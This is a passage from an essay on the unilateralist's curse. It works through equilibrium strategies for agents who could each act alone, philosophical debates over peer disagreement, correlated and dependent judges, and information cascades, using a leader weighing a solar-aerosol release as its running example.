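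*r* = (1 − 0.75*x*) / (1 − 0.25*x*).

An agent will randomise only if acting and holding back look equally good to her. In the decisive case, the silence of fourteen others must cancel her own favourable signal, so 3 × *r*¹⁴ = 1. This makes *r* about 0.925 and *x* about 14.5%, so each agent with a favourable signal should act roughly one time in seven.

For *n* agents whose signals are right with probability *p*, and who share an action threshold *q*, the same steps give

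*r* = [*q*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *q*)*p*)]^(1/(*n* − 1)) and *x* = (1 − *r*) / (*p* − (1 − *p*)*r*).

If *x* is above 1, agents should always act on a favourable signal, and if it is below 0, they never should. With signals that are right 75% of the time and a threshold of 50%, two agents should always act on a favourable signal. Each of three agents should do so 70% of the time, and each of five 43%.

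Few people would work this out for themselves. But *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many subjects under a unanimity rule voted against their own signals, roughly as the theory predicts.

### What the equilibrium achieves

The next table compares this equilibrium with three other ways the same fifteen agents could decide. The last column is the overall error rate, given that good and bad actions are equally common.

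| How the fifteen decide | They take a bad action | They miss a good action | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own favourable signal | 98.7% | under one in a billion | 49% |
| Each acts on a favourable signal 14.5% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides on her own signal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| They share their signals and follow the majority | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

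Fifteen agents who follow their own signals do hardly better than a coin toss, because at least one of them nearly always sees a favourable signal and acts. Careful reasoning lowers the group's error rate to 30%, but any one member would still make fewer errors if the other fourteen could not act. The agents get very little of the value of their combined evidence until they communicate.

Adding agents raises the overall error rate in equilibrium, from 25% with two agents to 27% with three, 29% with five and 30% with fifteen, and the rate approaches 31% as the number grows. The chance of taking a bad action falls only slightly, from 44% to 42%, while the chance of missing a good one rises from 6% to 19%. This rise occurs because each agent becomes more reluctant to act, which outweighs the effect of having more agents who could act. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same effect in juries,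 where requiring unanimity can make a larger jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

This seems to contradict the estimate model, in which careful agents did better than one agent alone and twenty did better than five. The results differ because every favourable signal in the game of fifteen is equally strong, so an agent who needs to be more cautious cannot insist on stronger evidence. She can only act less often on the evidence she has, which leaves her decision partly to chance. In the estimate model, an agent can ignore an estimate of 0.2 and act on an estimate of 2. Evidence about real policies usually varies in strength, so the estimate model is more realistic in that respect. The game is a better guide when everyone sees much the same kind of inconclusive evidence and nobody can hope for anything stronger.

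Both approaches require an agent to estimate how many others could act. The equilibrium still works fairly well when that estimate is moderately wrong. If agents believe there are fifteen of them and each acts 14.5% of the time on a favourable signal, their overall error rate is 35% when there are really thirty and 37% when there are really five. The group of thirty takes too many bad actions, and the group of five misses more than half of the good ones. Both do much better than a group of fifteen in which each agent follows her own signal, but an agent who cannot tell whether five or five hundred others could act will get little guidance from the formula.

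### When the best shared strategy is an equilibrium

In the game of fifteen, the probability of 14.5% also minimises the group's overall error if everyone has to use the same strategy. Members therefore have no reason to break the rule that is best for the group, although in principle such a rule could give them one. Armstrong proved in his 2012 report that this agreement between the individual's best choice and the group's is no coincidence.

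He assumed that the agents agree on the value of every outcome, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because they are identical, they will all arrive at the same strategy, which assigns a probability of acting to each possible observation. He proved that if the agents cannot improve on this shared strategy by all making the same small change to it, then it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

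The proof depends on two features. First, the agents are interchangeable, so a slight change in one agent's strategy has the same effect on the outcome as a change one *n*th the size by all *n* agents. If a small change by everyone would not help, a small change by one agent cannot help either. Second, the status quo survives only if every agent holds back, and the probability of that is a product with one factor for each agent. When the other factors stay fixed, the expected value is linear in one agent's strategy. Therefore, if a small step in some direction brings no benefit, a large step in the same direction brings none.

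McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used related properties of games in which everyone has the same interests. He showed that the simple versions of Condorcet's theorem, which assume sincere voting, have counterparts for voters who reason strategically. Groups can therefore still benefit from voting despite Austen-Smith and Banks's objection, although the objection does mean that a person's vote may not reveal their evidence.

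Armstrong's result shows that if the others follow the best shared rule, an altruist cannot expect to do better by acting more boldly, however sure she is of her motives. Following the cautious rule therefore need not mean letting the world down. The result has several limits, the first of which Armstrong himself identifies.

When the shared strategy involves randomising, the equilibrium is weak, meaning that a single agent can change her probabilities without making the outcome worse. Suppose fourteen of the fifteen agents act on favourable signals 14.5% of the time. The fifteenth could act on every favourable signal, or on none, and the overall error rate would remain 30%. She therefore has no reason either to keep to the rule or to depart from it, but this holds only while the others do not reason the same way. If all fifteen acted on every favourable signal, the error rate would return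 to 49%.

A strategy can be an equilibrium and still be bad. If all fifteen agents act regardless of their signals, no agent can change the outcome by holding back alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but the group is wrong half the time. The theorem applies to the best shared strategy, so the agents can rely on it only if they have all found that strategy.

The result doesn't require all the agents to be identical. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends it to any game in which everyone receives the same payoff and some of the players are interchangeable. Interchangeable players must share a strategy, but the others may have their own. The agents may also have different abilities, as long as they choose their strategies before learning their roles. The result still holds with small differences in payoffs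 and small departures from the best strategy.

The same work shows what agents lose when they all follow one strategy. In its simplest example, two self-driving taxis must serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 points if the taxis take different groups and 1 point if they go to the same place. If both must use the same strategy, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 points on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other's destination is random, but assigning one to each group would earn 2 points every time. Emmons and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of such games, players can improve on the best shared strategy by jointly switching to different strategies if and only if the shared strategy involves randomising. They cited the curse as an example of the serious coordination failures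 that such instability might cause.

The game of fifteen fits this pattern. If one agent became slightly more willing to act on a favourable signal and another became less willing by the same amount, the group's error rate would fall, although neither change alone would affect it. If such shifts continued as far as possible, one agent would always act on a favourable signal, the other fourteen would never act, and the error rate would be 25%. No other assignment of roles does better while the agents cannot share their evidence. But they must agree in advance on who will act, and fifteen people who do not know of one another's existence cannot do that.

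## Whether a lone dissenter may hold her ground

The calculations so far have treated the dissenter's own verdict as one piece of evidence among others, weighted only by how reliable she is. Philosophers disagree about whether a person should see her own judgement that way. On conciliatory views, someone who learns that her peers disagree with her should usually become much less confident, while on steadfast views she may usually stay about as confident as before.

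*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) argues for conciliation with a case about a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them works out in her head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. Over years of such dinners the two have usually agreed, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel as sure as they usually do. Christensen thinks the first friend should now consider $45 about as likely as $43.

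### The argument for giving way

The argument runs as follows:

- Her friend is a peer. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines this by what she thinks before doing the sum, namely that if the two of them disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong.
- When she asks which of them made the mistake, she must set aside the calculation in dispute. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, calls this requirement Independence.
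- Nothing else she knows favours her own answer.
- If a mistake of hers would explain the disagreement as well as a mistake of his, she should move her opinion towards his.

Most of the controversy concerns Independence. Without it, she could reason that the shares are $43 and her friend said $45, so he must have made a mistake. Elga objects to such reasoning with an example in which two friends judge a series of horse races without ever learning who won. Whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After twenty disagreements, she should be about 95% confident that she has been right more often than he has. She would then have evidence that she is the better judge merely from comparing his verdicts with her own, which Elga considers absurd.

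The philosopher Richard Foley objects that nobody can judge a disagreement from a neutral position. To the woman who got $43, her friend's answer of $45 is wrong, and that is itself a sign that he has become unreliable. Christensen replies that if she had been asked before doing the sum, she would have said that, given those two answers, each of them was equally likely to be wrong. She would already have known that her own reasoning would seem convincing to her, so she learns nothing new when it does.

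To show how far a dissenter should move, Christensen imagines a doctor who is 65% confident in one diagnosis while her colleague is 65% confident in another. If long experience had shown the colleague to be slightly more reliable, the doctor should treat the patient for the colleague's diagnosis, even though she finds only her own reasoning convincing. If a slight difference in reliability is enough to favour the colleague's diagnosis, equal reliability should leave the two diagnoses about equally likely.

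Independence allows a person to dismiss some answers. If the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the diner can keep her answer of $43. Christensen argues that she may because she has checked her answer against the total, a far more reliable method than mental arithmetic, and has no reason to think her friend did the same. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples to Independence and defends a reworded version, so philosophers have not settled exactly what the principle should require.

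### Ten diners instead of one

Suppose the table is larger and ten other diners, each working separately, all get $45. Assume that every diner is right nine times in ten, and that one who makes a mistake is equally likely to get any of ten wrong amounts. Each answer of $45 is then 90 times as likely if $45 is correct as if $43 is correct. The first diner's answer cancels the dissenter's own, leaving even odds. The second lowers the probability of $43 to about 1%. After the tenth, the odds against $43 are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and the only serious doubt left is whether the ten worked separately.

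Christensen makes the same point with seventeen diners who are all expert calculators. He thinks someone who disagreed with them and remained as confident as before would be grossly irrational, even if that person's answer happened to be right. Elga accepts that 99 peers should swamp a person's own view, though he admits this feels a little odd outside arithmetic.

When ten people decline to act, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if ten people had got the same answer to a sum. People who get a sum wrong seldom get the same wrong answer, but there are only two verdicts on whether to act, so everyone who misjudges a good action reaches the same wrong verdict. If people are right 90% of the time, each yes or no changes the odds by a factor of 9, compared with 90 for a sum where the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Most judgements about whether to cool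 the planet are also much less than 90% reliable.

### Peers on tangled questions

Conciliation seems to require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, since intelligent and well-informed people disagree about them. Elga replies that people have fewer peers on such questions than they suppose. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and the role of rights in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about it.

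Elga thinks that if Ann set aside the related questions too, she would have put aside so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. Christensen reports the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's objection that Ann may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. If Ann thinks those qualities lead people to correct answers, she has some basis for judging how reliable Beth is.

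Elga's answer is risky for someone who could act alone. A leader who wants to release aerosols probably also disagrees with the other governments about how fast the climate is warming, how rainfall would respond and how well states could manage the programme. She could refuse to count any of the nineteen as her equals on those grounds, and the more unusual her views, the more easily she could do so. She can compare her record with theirs on any related questions that have since been settled. If none have, she has no independent reason to think either that the others are her equals or that she is better.

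Christensen considers an extreme form of this difficulty, in which somebody challenges virtually everything a person believes, including her belief that she can reason. If she had to give way whenever she could not independently show that the challenger was less reliable, she would have to doubt nearly everything. He suggests that she needs to give way only to the extent that she has strong positive reason to think the other person is likely to be right. The leader usually has some such reason, because governments that commission studies and employ scientists know something about the subject.

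### What the evidence actually supports

Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that conciliation neglects how well each person reasoned. In Christensen's version of Kelly's example, Rita and Wayne study the same evidence, which supports 80% confidence in a claim. Rita reads it correctly and is 80% confident, while Wayne misreads it and is 20% confident. If both move to 50%, their beliefs depend only on their reactions to the evidence and not on the evidence itself. A stranger who knew only the two figures might reasonably settle on 50%, but Rita and Wayne still have the evidence.

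Kelly adds a case in which both people misjudge the evidence. It supports a claim to only 30%, but one person is 70% confident and the other 90%. They meet and settle on the average, 80%. Neither had good reason to be so confident before they met, and it is hard to believe that meeting someone who made the same mistake gave them one.

Christensen accepts that neither Wayne nor this overconfident pair ends up with a fully rational belief. He takes conciliation to concern only how to treat evidence that one may have made a mistake, and responding properly to that evidence does not repair earlier errors. But Rita has such evidence too, although hers is misleading. He compares her to a doctor who works out a dosage and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. The doctor must have someone check the dosage, even if she is among the 1% who get it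 right.

That answer seems right as advice to someone deciding what to do. Wayne's reading seems as convincing to him as Rita's does to her, so both will in practice follow a rule that lets whoever reasoned correctly stand firm. Kelly's point also weakens as more peers disagree with Rita. The original evidence stays the same, while each peer who independently rejects her reading gives her another reason to suspect that she has made Wayne's mistake. But Kelly's example of the overconfident pair should worry a large group as well. If nineteen governments take comfort from one another's refusals without going back to the studies, they can become very sure of something the studies do not support.

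Some steadfast philosophers argue instead that the same evidence can make more than one opinion reasonable. Kelly describes two people who hold slightly different probabilities and recognise each other's as reasonable, and he doubts that either has to change. Christensen tests this idea on two doctors who weigh a theory's simplicity and its fit with the data differently. One favours a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment. It would seem wrong for her to order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's diagnosis just as well. The same would apply to the leader if she released aerosols over everyone while granting that the refusals were as well founded as her own view. If nineteen peers hold similar opinions and hers is far from all of them, it is the one most likely to fall outside the reasonable range.

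### Confidence from careful checking

The restaurant case changes if the diner works out the sum on paper, checks it by another method and confirms it several times on a reliable calculator. Her friend, who has also been writing and pressing buttons, says he keeps getting $45. Many people think she should hardly change her mind. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose view Christensen discusses, uses cases like this against conciliation. When someone is highly confident and has good reason to be, the disagreement can show that something is wrong with the other person. The diner can be fairly sure that she is not joking or confused, but less sure that he isn't.

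Christensen thinks this reasoning may be compatible with Independence. Two people who carefully check the same sum almost never get different answers. If they do, one of them is probably impaired or insincere, and she can rule that out better for herself than for him. The argument would work equally well if her answer had been $45 and his $43.

Her advantage is small, and it soon disappears as more people disagree with her. If she puts the chance that something has gone badly wrong with her at 1 in 1,000 and the chance for any given friend at 1 in 100, the odds are about ten to one in her favour when one friend disagrees. If a second friend independently gets $45 too, both would have to be impaired or insincere for her to be right, a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and the odds become about ten to one against her. Ten friends could still be playing a joke together, but nineteen governments that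 decline to release aerosols are presumably sincere. The leader also cannot check the effects of a release on a calculator, so she is unlikely to be entitled to that degree of confidence.

### Whether conciliation undermines itself

Many able philosophers reject conciliatory views. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes in giving a peer's opinion equal weight should therefore become less confident in that view. The position is also hard to keep stable, because someone who loses confidence in conciliation has less reason to give way in other disputes, and may then decide that she gave way too much in this one. Christensen accepts that he should not be highly confident in conciliation, though he told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in it than it permits.

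Elga later argued that a basic rule of reasoning cannot be correct if it can recommend against itself. But Christensen notes that nearly every sensible rule about disagreement has this feature. Someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes should surely become less confident on learning that many people who know more have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion. If enough experts rejected even this rule, its followers would have to doubt it too, but that possibility is hardly a reason to abandon it now.

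Uncertainty about conciliation also does little to justify the leader in acting. Suppose she finds two views equally plausible, a steadfast one that lets her remain 90% confident and a conciliatory one on which nineteen independent refusals reduce her confidence to close to zero. Averaging the two leaves her about 45% confident, well below the 80% she needs to act. To reach 80%, she would have to be about 89% sure that the steadfast view is correct. Philosophers dispute whether their theories can be weighed this way, but a leader who rejects the method still needs some reason to act as if the steadfast view were certain.

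### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two ideally rational people must assign the same probability to a claim if they start with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for the claim. This holds even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

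In the proof, each person's evidence divides the possible states of the world into cells. She knows which cell she is in but cannot distinguish the possibilities within it. If her probability *a* and his probability *b* for the claim are common knowledge, then some set of possibilities consists of whole cells of hers and also of whole cells of his, and throughout that set she would hold *a* and he would hold *b*. The claim has probability *a* in each of her cells in the set, so its probability over the whole set is *a*. By the same reasoning with his cells, it is *b*. Since they started with the same priors, *a* and *b* must be equal.

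Agreement of this kind does not show that people have pooled their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and two people each see a different one. Each puts the probability that the coins match at 50% and knows that the other does too, so they agree. But if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem settles practical disputes. Real people may start with different priors, and it is hard to make everyone's honest probability common knowledge, especially when a government announces only its refusal. When disagreement persists, the theorem implies that some condition has failed, but not which one or who is at fault. It also doesn't determine who should change their mind, since a leader could satisfy it either by persuading nineteen governments or by giving way to them.

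### Why combining opinions is not averaging

Elga and Christensen both deny that conciliation always requires splitting the difference, though critics often describe it that way. Christensen's counterexample is the dosage case, in which two doctors who separately reach the same answer should end up more confident than either was alone. Easwaran and colleagues used the same case to defend multiplying odds.

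Suppose three governments each start out 50% confident that releasing aerosols would be good, and separate evidence raises each to 70%. Each would need to be 80% confident to act, so all three decline. But 70% confidence is odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the three odds together gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Their combined evidence therefore justifies a release that none of them would undertake, while anyone who saw only the three refusals would conclude that it wasn't justified.

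Multiplying would be a mistake if the three had all studied the same data. Two weather forecasters who both put the chance of rain at 70% after reading the same charts should not conclude that it is 84%, because they share the same remaining doubt about the weather. In the dosage case, each doctor's remaining doubt is about whether she has made a slip, and her colleague's separate result helps settle that. Before combining opinions, a dissenter needs to find out what her peers are unsure about as well as how unsure they are.

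### The dispute over modesty

Gregory Lewis's essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* was part of a 2017 debate about how far people should trust their own judgement against that of experts. Lewis argued that a person should give her own view no more weight than she would if someone else with the same qualifications held it. He distinguished how likely a claim seems to her on her own judgement from how likely she thinks it is all things considered, which is close to the distinction between an own estimate and an overall belief. She can keep reporting how things seem to her, so that others can use her evidence, and still base her decisions on the balance of informed opinion.

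Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* rejected modesty as a general policy, arguing that the trust a group deserves depends on whether its members have incentives to find the right answer and act on it. An amateur will rarely spot a mispriced share, because anyone who noticed the error could profit by trading on it. But a central banker may lose nothing by keeping a bad policy. Yudkowsky described siding with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and treating his wife's winter depression with far more lamps than usual after finding no study that had tried it.

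Lewis can agree that poor incentives make experts less reliable. He was more worried that people too easily find reasons to treat themselves as exceptions. This is especially serious in a unilateralist situation, where the person most inclined to think the others incompetent may simply have the most inflated estimate of the action's value. Yudkowsky's examples also put other people at less risk than releasing aerosols would, since he could not set Japan's monetary policy and his household could turn off the lamps. His argument is a good reason to examine why a group declined, but a leader who suspects that the other governments feared blame still has to show that this fear, rather than the merits of the release, explains their refusals.

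### What entitles a dissenter to discount the group

A dissenter may discount the others if she has a reason that does not depend on her already being right. Strong conviction is not such a reason, since the others may feel it too. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who defends keeping one's views on contested questions, wrote of "some sort of incommunicable insight", but that is not such a reason either. Christensen objects that if her only evidence that the others lack the insight is that they disagree with her, she is no better placed than the diner who concludes from her own sum that her friend has made a mistake.

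The leader has a better reason to hold her ground if she has information that the group lacked and that others can check. If she has measurements from a small trial that no other government has seen, the others refused without that evidence. She should still ask how they would probably have judged with the data, and show it to them where that is safe. The size of her advantage matters too. Christensen imagines two people who have polled similar populations and notes that the one with the slightly larger sample should still move substantially towards the other's result.

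She may also be able to identify a specific error. Suppose the bill for eleven diners is $390, but ten of them mistakenly added a $20 bottle of wine that the waiter had crossed off. With the tip, and rounding up to the next dollar, the correct share is $43, but they got $45. Because one oversight explains all ten answers, their agreement is no longer much evidence that they are right. She can also point to the crossed-out line without relying on her own arithmetic. If the ten look at it and explain that the waiter later brought the bottle after all, she no longer has that reason to discount their answer.

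A better track record can also justify holding out, but being more accurate than any one peer is not enough against many, as the arithmetic of refusals showed. The most relevant evidence is how often she has been right when she alone disagreed with a comparable group. Suppose she was right on eight of ten such occasions. If every success rate seemed equally likely at the start, her chance of being right next time is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, which is still below an 80% threshold. Nine successes would give 83%. She must count every such occasion, including the embarrassing ones, and somebody must have found out who was right. Hardly anyone considering a rare and irreversible action will have a record like that, so she will usually need to point to information or an error that the others can check.

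## When the group's restraint is weak evidence

A leader who has no special information and no record of being right when others disagreed may still have good reason to give the refusals little weight. Nineteen refusals lowered her confidence from 90% to 0.4%, but that calculation assumed each government had judged the merits independently. Real governments read the same journals, run the same few climate models and watch what their neighbours do. Some decline for reasons unrelated to whether the release would be good.

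### Judges who share an error

Correlation measures how far two judges' errors go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. Suppose *N* governments each estimate the value of the release. Their errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The average of the *N* estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

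The average of *n* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be just as accurate:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges count as | 20 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
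| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If governments' errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.3, twenty governments provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and a thousand would provide hardly more. Averaging their judgments cancels the errors particular to each government but not the error they all share, so the effective number of independent governments never exceeds 1/*r*, however many take part. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

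Researchers can measure the loss when judges have answered many questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI language models from seven model families on judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Together, the nine gave about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above. Governments considering an unprecedented release have no such record, so the leader has to guess the correlation from how those governments formed their views.

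If she counts the nineteen refusals as three, her confidence falls to 73% instead of 0.4%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to the average of numerical estimates and a refusal is just a no.

Discounting the others' estimates for a shared error helps her case less if she shares that error. If her estimate comes from the same climate model as everyone else's, all twenty estimates contain the same mistake, and hers differs from the rest only because of her own separate error. The plain average is still the best way to combine the estimates, with hers counting for one twentieth, though everyone should trust that average less. If her evidence is entirely separate and just as accurate as any one of theirs, the other nineteen estimates count as the equivalent of three independent ones. Her weight then rises to about a quarter, so the others still outweigh her.

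Unanimity can be a sign that the group relied on a common source. Nineteen independent governments that are each right 60% of the time would all decline a bad action only about once in 16,000 cases. Suppose the leader had thought there was a 1% chance that they would all follow a single study, also right 60% of the time, and a 99% chance that they would judge independently. Once all nineteen have declined, the single study is by far the more likely explanation. Their refusals together then count for about as much as one, and her confidence that the action is good falls only to 86%.

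This result would change if the peers were more skilful. If each government and the study were right 90% of the time, nineteen independent governments would all decline a bad action about one time in seven, so unanimity would not be very surprising. With the same 1% doubt about their independence, she would then be only 6% confident that the action is good. A small suspicion that the governments shared a source therefore matters most when the question is hard and their agreement is otherwise difficult to explain.

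### Whether a follower's refusal adds anything

Two governments can also agree because one follows the other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice should side with the more numerous experts, and imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who already knows his view gains no further evidence from theirs.

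His argument applies directly to refusals. Once one government has declined, the refusal of a second multiplies the odds that the action is good by

P(second declines | first declined, action good) / P(second declines | first declined, action bad).

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the second refusal adds no evidence. A government that follows its ally's refusals 80% of the time, whether or not the ally is right, therefore adds no more evidence than one that always follows. Goldman calls a person who follows someone else in this way a non-discriminating reflector.

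A second government's refusal adds evidence if that government might have supported a good action that the first had wrongly declined. This could be because it ran its own experiments, or because it looked for objections to the first government's reasons that the first had missed, and found none that held up. Goldman thinks that even when neither of two experts in a field follows the other, it is extremely common for both to have learned from the same third person, so a novice shouldn't presume that they are independent.

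In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey goes further and rejects the common view that a wholly dependent opinion counts for nothing. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) explains her argument with an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic problem. If Chad first checks the answer, his agreement is some evidence that it is right. If he checks only that Beth is generally good at logic, his agreement is evidence that she is reliable. If he would copy anyone, he is not a peer, so no special rule about dependence is needed to explain why his answer is worthless.

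A critical follower's agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose a second government adopts the first one's refusal unless it finds a mistake, and that it finds half of all mistakes. If the action is bad, the refusal is correct and the second government always agrees, but if the action is good, it agrees only half the time. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which makes it stronger evidence against the action than an independent refusal by a government that is right 60% of the time, where the ratio is 2/3.

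Barnett accepts that checking matters but denies that Lackey has shown dependence to be irrelevant. He imagines that one person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements while millions of others judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely. Everyone is rational and equally accurate, and nobody has copied anyone else, but the millions of verdicts count as one because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's verdict could have predicted the rest.

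He builds his own account on that kind of prediction. A second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have been certain of it in advance. Agreement alone does not show dependence, because two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two times in three. The leader should therefore ask whether one government's refusal would make another's more likely, first assuming that the release would be good and then assuming that it would be bad. If the answer is no both times, the refusals are independent. If nineteen governments all fed the same data into the same model, she could have predicted the other eighteen refusals from the first, even if the governments never spoke to one another.

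But an opinion can be unpredictable and still have no value. Barnett describes a student who tosses a coin to decide which of two classmates to copy. Nobody can predict his answer, but someone who already knows both classmates' answers can learn only how the coin landed from his.

### Twenty refusals in a row

When people decide one after another, sensible reasoning can make their choices depend on earlier ones. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled people who decide in a fixed order and have no desire to conform. Each person has one private signal and sees what earlier people did, but not why. An information cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on her signal, so her decision gives later people no new evidence.

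Suppose governments decide in turn whether to take an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each government receives a signal that is right 75% of the time, and acts if it thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad.

1. The first government follows its signal. It declines, so everyone can infer that its signal was unfavourable, and the odds that the action is good become 1 to 3.
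2. The second declines if its signal is unfavourable. If its signal is favourable, the two signals cancel, and the model has it toss a coin. It would therefore decline a good action 62.5% of the time and a bad one 87.5% of the time. Its refusal has a ratio of 5/7, which takes the odds to 1 to 4.2.
3. The third could have a favourable signal, which would triple the odds, but only to 1 to 1.4. It therefore declines whatever its signal.
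4. The fourth knows that the third would have declined in any case and learns nothing from it. It is in the same position as the third was, so it declines too, and so does every government after it.

After twenty refusals, an observer should put the chance that the action is good at 19%. If the refusals had been independent, the chance would be about one in 3.5 billion. The twenty refusals are slightly weaker evidence than two unfavourable signals, which would have put the chance at 10%, because the second government might have received a favourable signal and refused on a coin toss.

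A cascade can usually lead people either to act or to refrain, as when teenagers copy each other in taking drugs or in avoiding them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a paper sent to one journal after another is a special case, because the first acceptance ends the process and only rejections can accumulate. Similarly, in a unilateralist situation, the first government to release the aerosols settles the question for the rest, so only refusals can accumulate.

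In this example the governments together reject a good action 16% of the time and take a bad one 34% of the time. Their average error rate is 25%, the same as that of a single government deciding alone. They avoid the curse by watching one another, but they gain nothing from the other eighteen or more signals.

If each government needed to be 80% confident before acting, no single signal could justify acting. Every government would decline whatever its signal, so even the first refusal would provide no information and the odds would not change.

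The order of decisions also matters. If the first government's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second will defer to it even when its own signal points the other way, and the whole series of decisions will reflect only the first government's signal. If the first government's signal is slightly less accurate than the rest, the second follows its own signal, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone after it is better off. A respected government that announces its decision early can therefore leave the group worse informed than a less respected one would.

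Cascades are also easy to break. In the example above, suppose someone publishes a favourable trial result that is only 60% reliable. Even after a thousand refusals, the next government with a favourable signal of its own would then think the action more likely good than bad, and would act. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible case among Iowa farmers, who waited an average of nine years between first hearing of hybrid corn and planting it. The researchers think further evidence that it worked probably led the farmers to switch, though the farmers may have had other reasons to be slow.

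Better still, governments could publish their findings along with their decisions. In the model, public signals keep accumulating even while each new government declines, so enough favourable ones will eventually change the outcome. A leader facing a long run of refusals should find out which governments decided first and what the later ones examined for themselves.

### Peers who have already allowed for the curse

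Caution can hide information even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose a dissenter in the game of fifteen agents has a favourable signal and learns that the other fourteen have declined. If the others simply act on their own signals, the odds that the action is good are about 1 to 1.6 million. If they are playing the equilibrium, most of those who saw favourable evidence would have declined too, so the fourteen refusals count only as much as one unfavourable signal, which cancels her own and leaves a 50% chance that it is good.

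An observer with no signal of her own faces the same difficulty. When all fifteen agents decline, she should put the chance that the action is good at about one in 14 million if they followed their signals, but at 24% if they were playing the equilibrium.

The loss is smaller when evidence varies in strength. In the model where twenty agents each estimate the action's value, the best shared cut-off was about 1.84. Suppose an observer knows that the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, then learns that nineteen agents have declined. If they would have acted on any estimate above zero, the chance that the action is good is less than one in a trillion. If they were using the cut-off of 1.84, the chance is about 1.5%. Those refusals are still strong evidence, because if the action were worth +1, at least one of the nineteen estimates would very probably have exceeded 1.84.

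A dissenter in that model with an estimate of 2 should still act if her nineteen peers use the cut-off. The cut-off already allows for their refusals, so the expected value of acting is slightly above zero. If her peers would have acted on any positive estimate, the same refusals lower the expected value to about −1.2.

Later observers can therefore learn less from a group's restraint when the group follows the principle of conformity. If they do not know how cautious the group was, they will mistake refusals made out of caution for judgments that the action was bad, and become too pessimistic. If they then decline too, their refusals will mislead the next group further, and a good proposal could go untried for decades. To prevent this, those who decline can record their decision, what they thought of the action on their own evidence, and how confident they would have needed to be to act.

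### Refusals that are not verdicts on the action

A government may also decline without judging whether the action would be good, or despite judging that it would. Suppose half of all governments would decline any such proposal regardless of its merits, and the rest judge it on the merits and are right 60% of the time. A randomly chosen government then has a 0.7 probability of declining if the action is good and 0.8 if it is bad, a ratio of 0.875. Nineteen refusals lower the leader's confidence that the action is good from 90% to 42%. If nine in ten governments would decline regardless, her confidence falls only to 86%.

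She can do better by finding out which governments considered the merits. If domestic law barred seventeen of the nineteen from acting and only the other two considered the merits, she should count two refusals, which bring her exactly to her 80% threshold.

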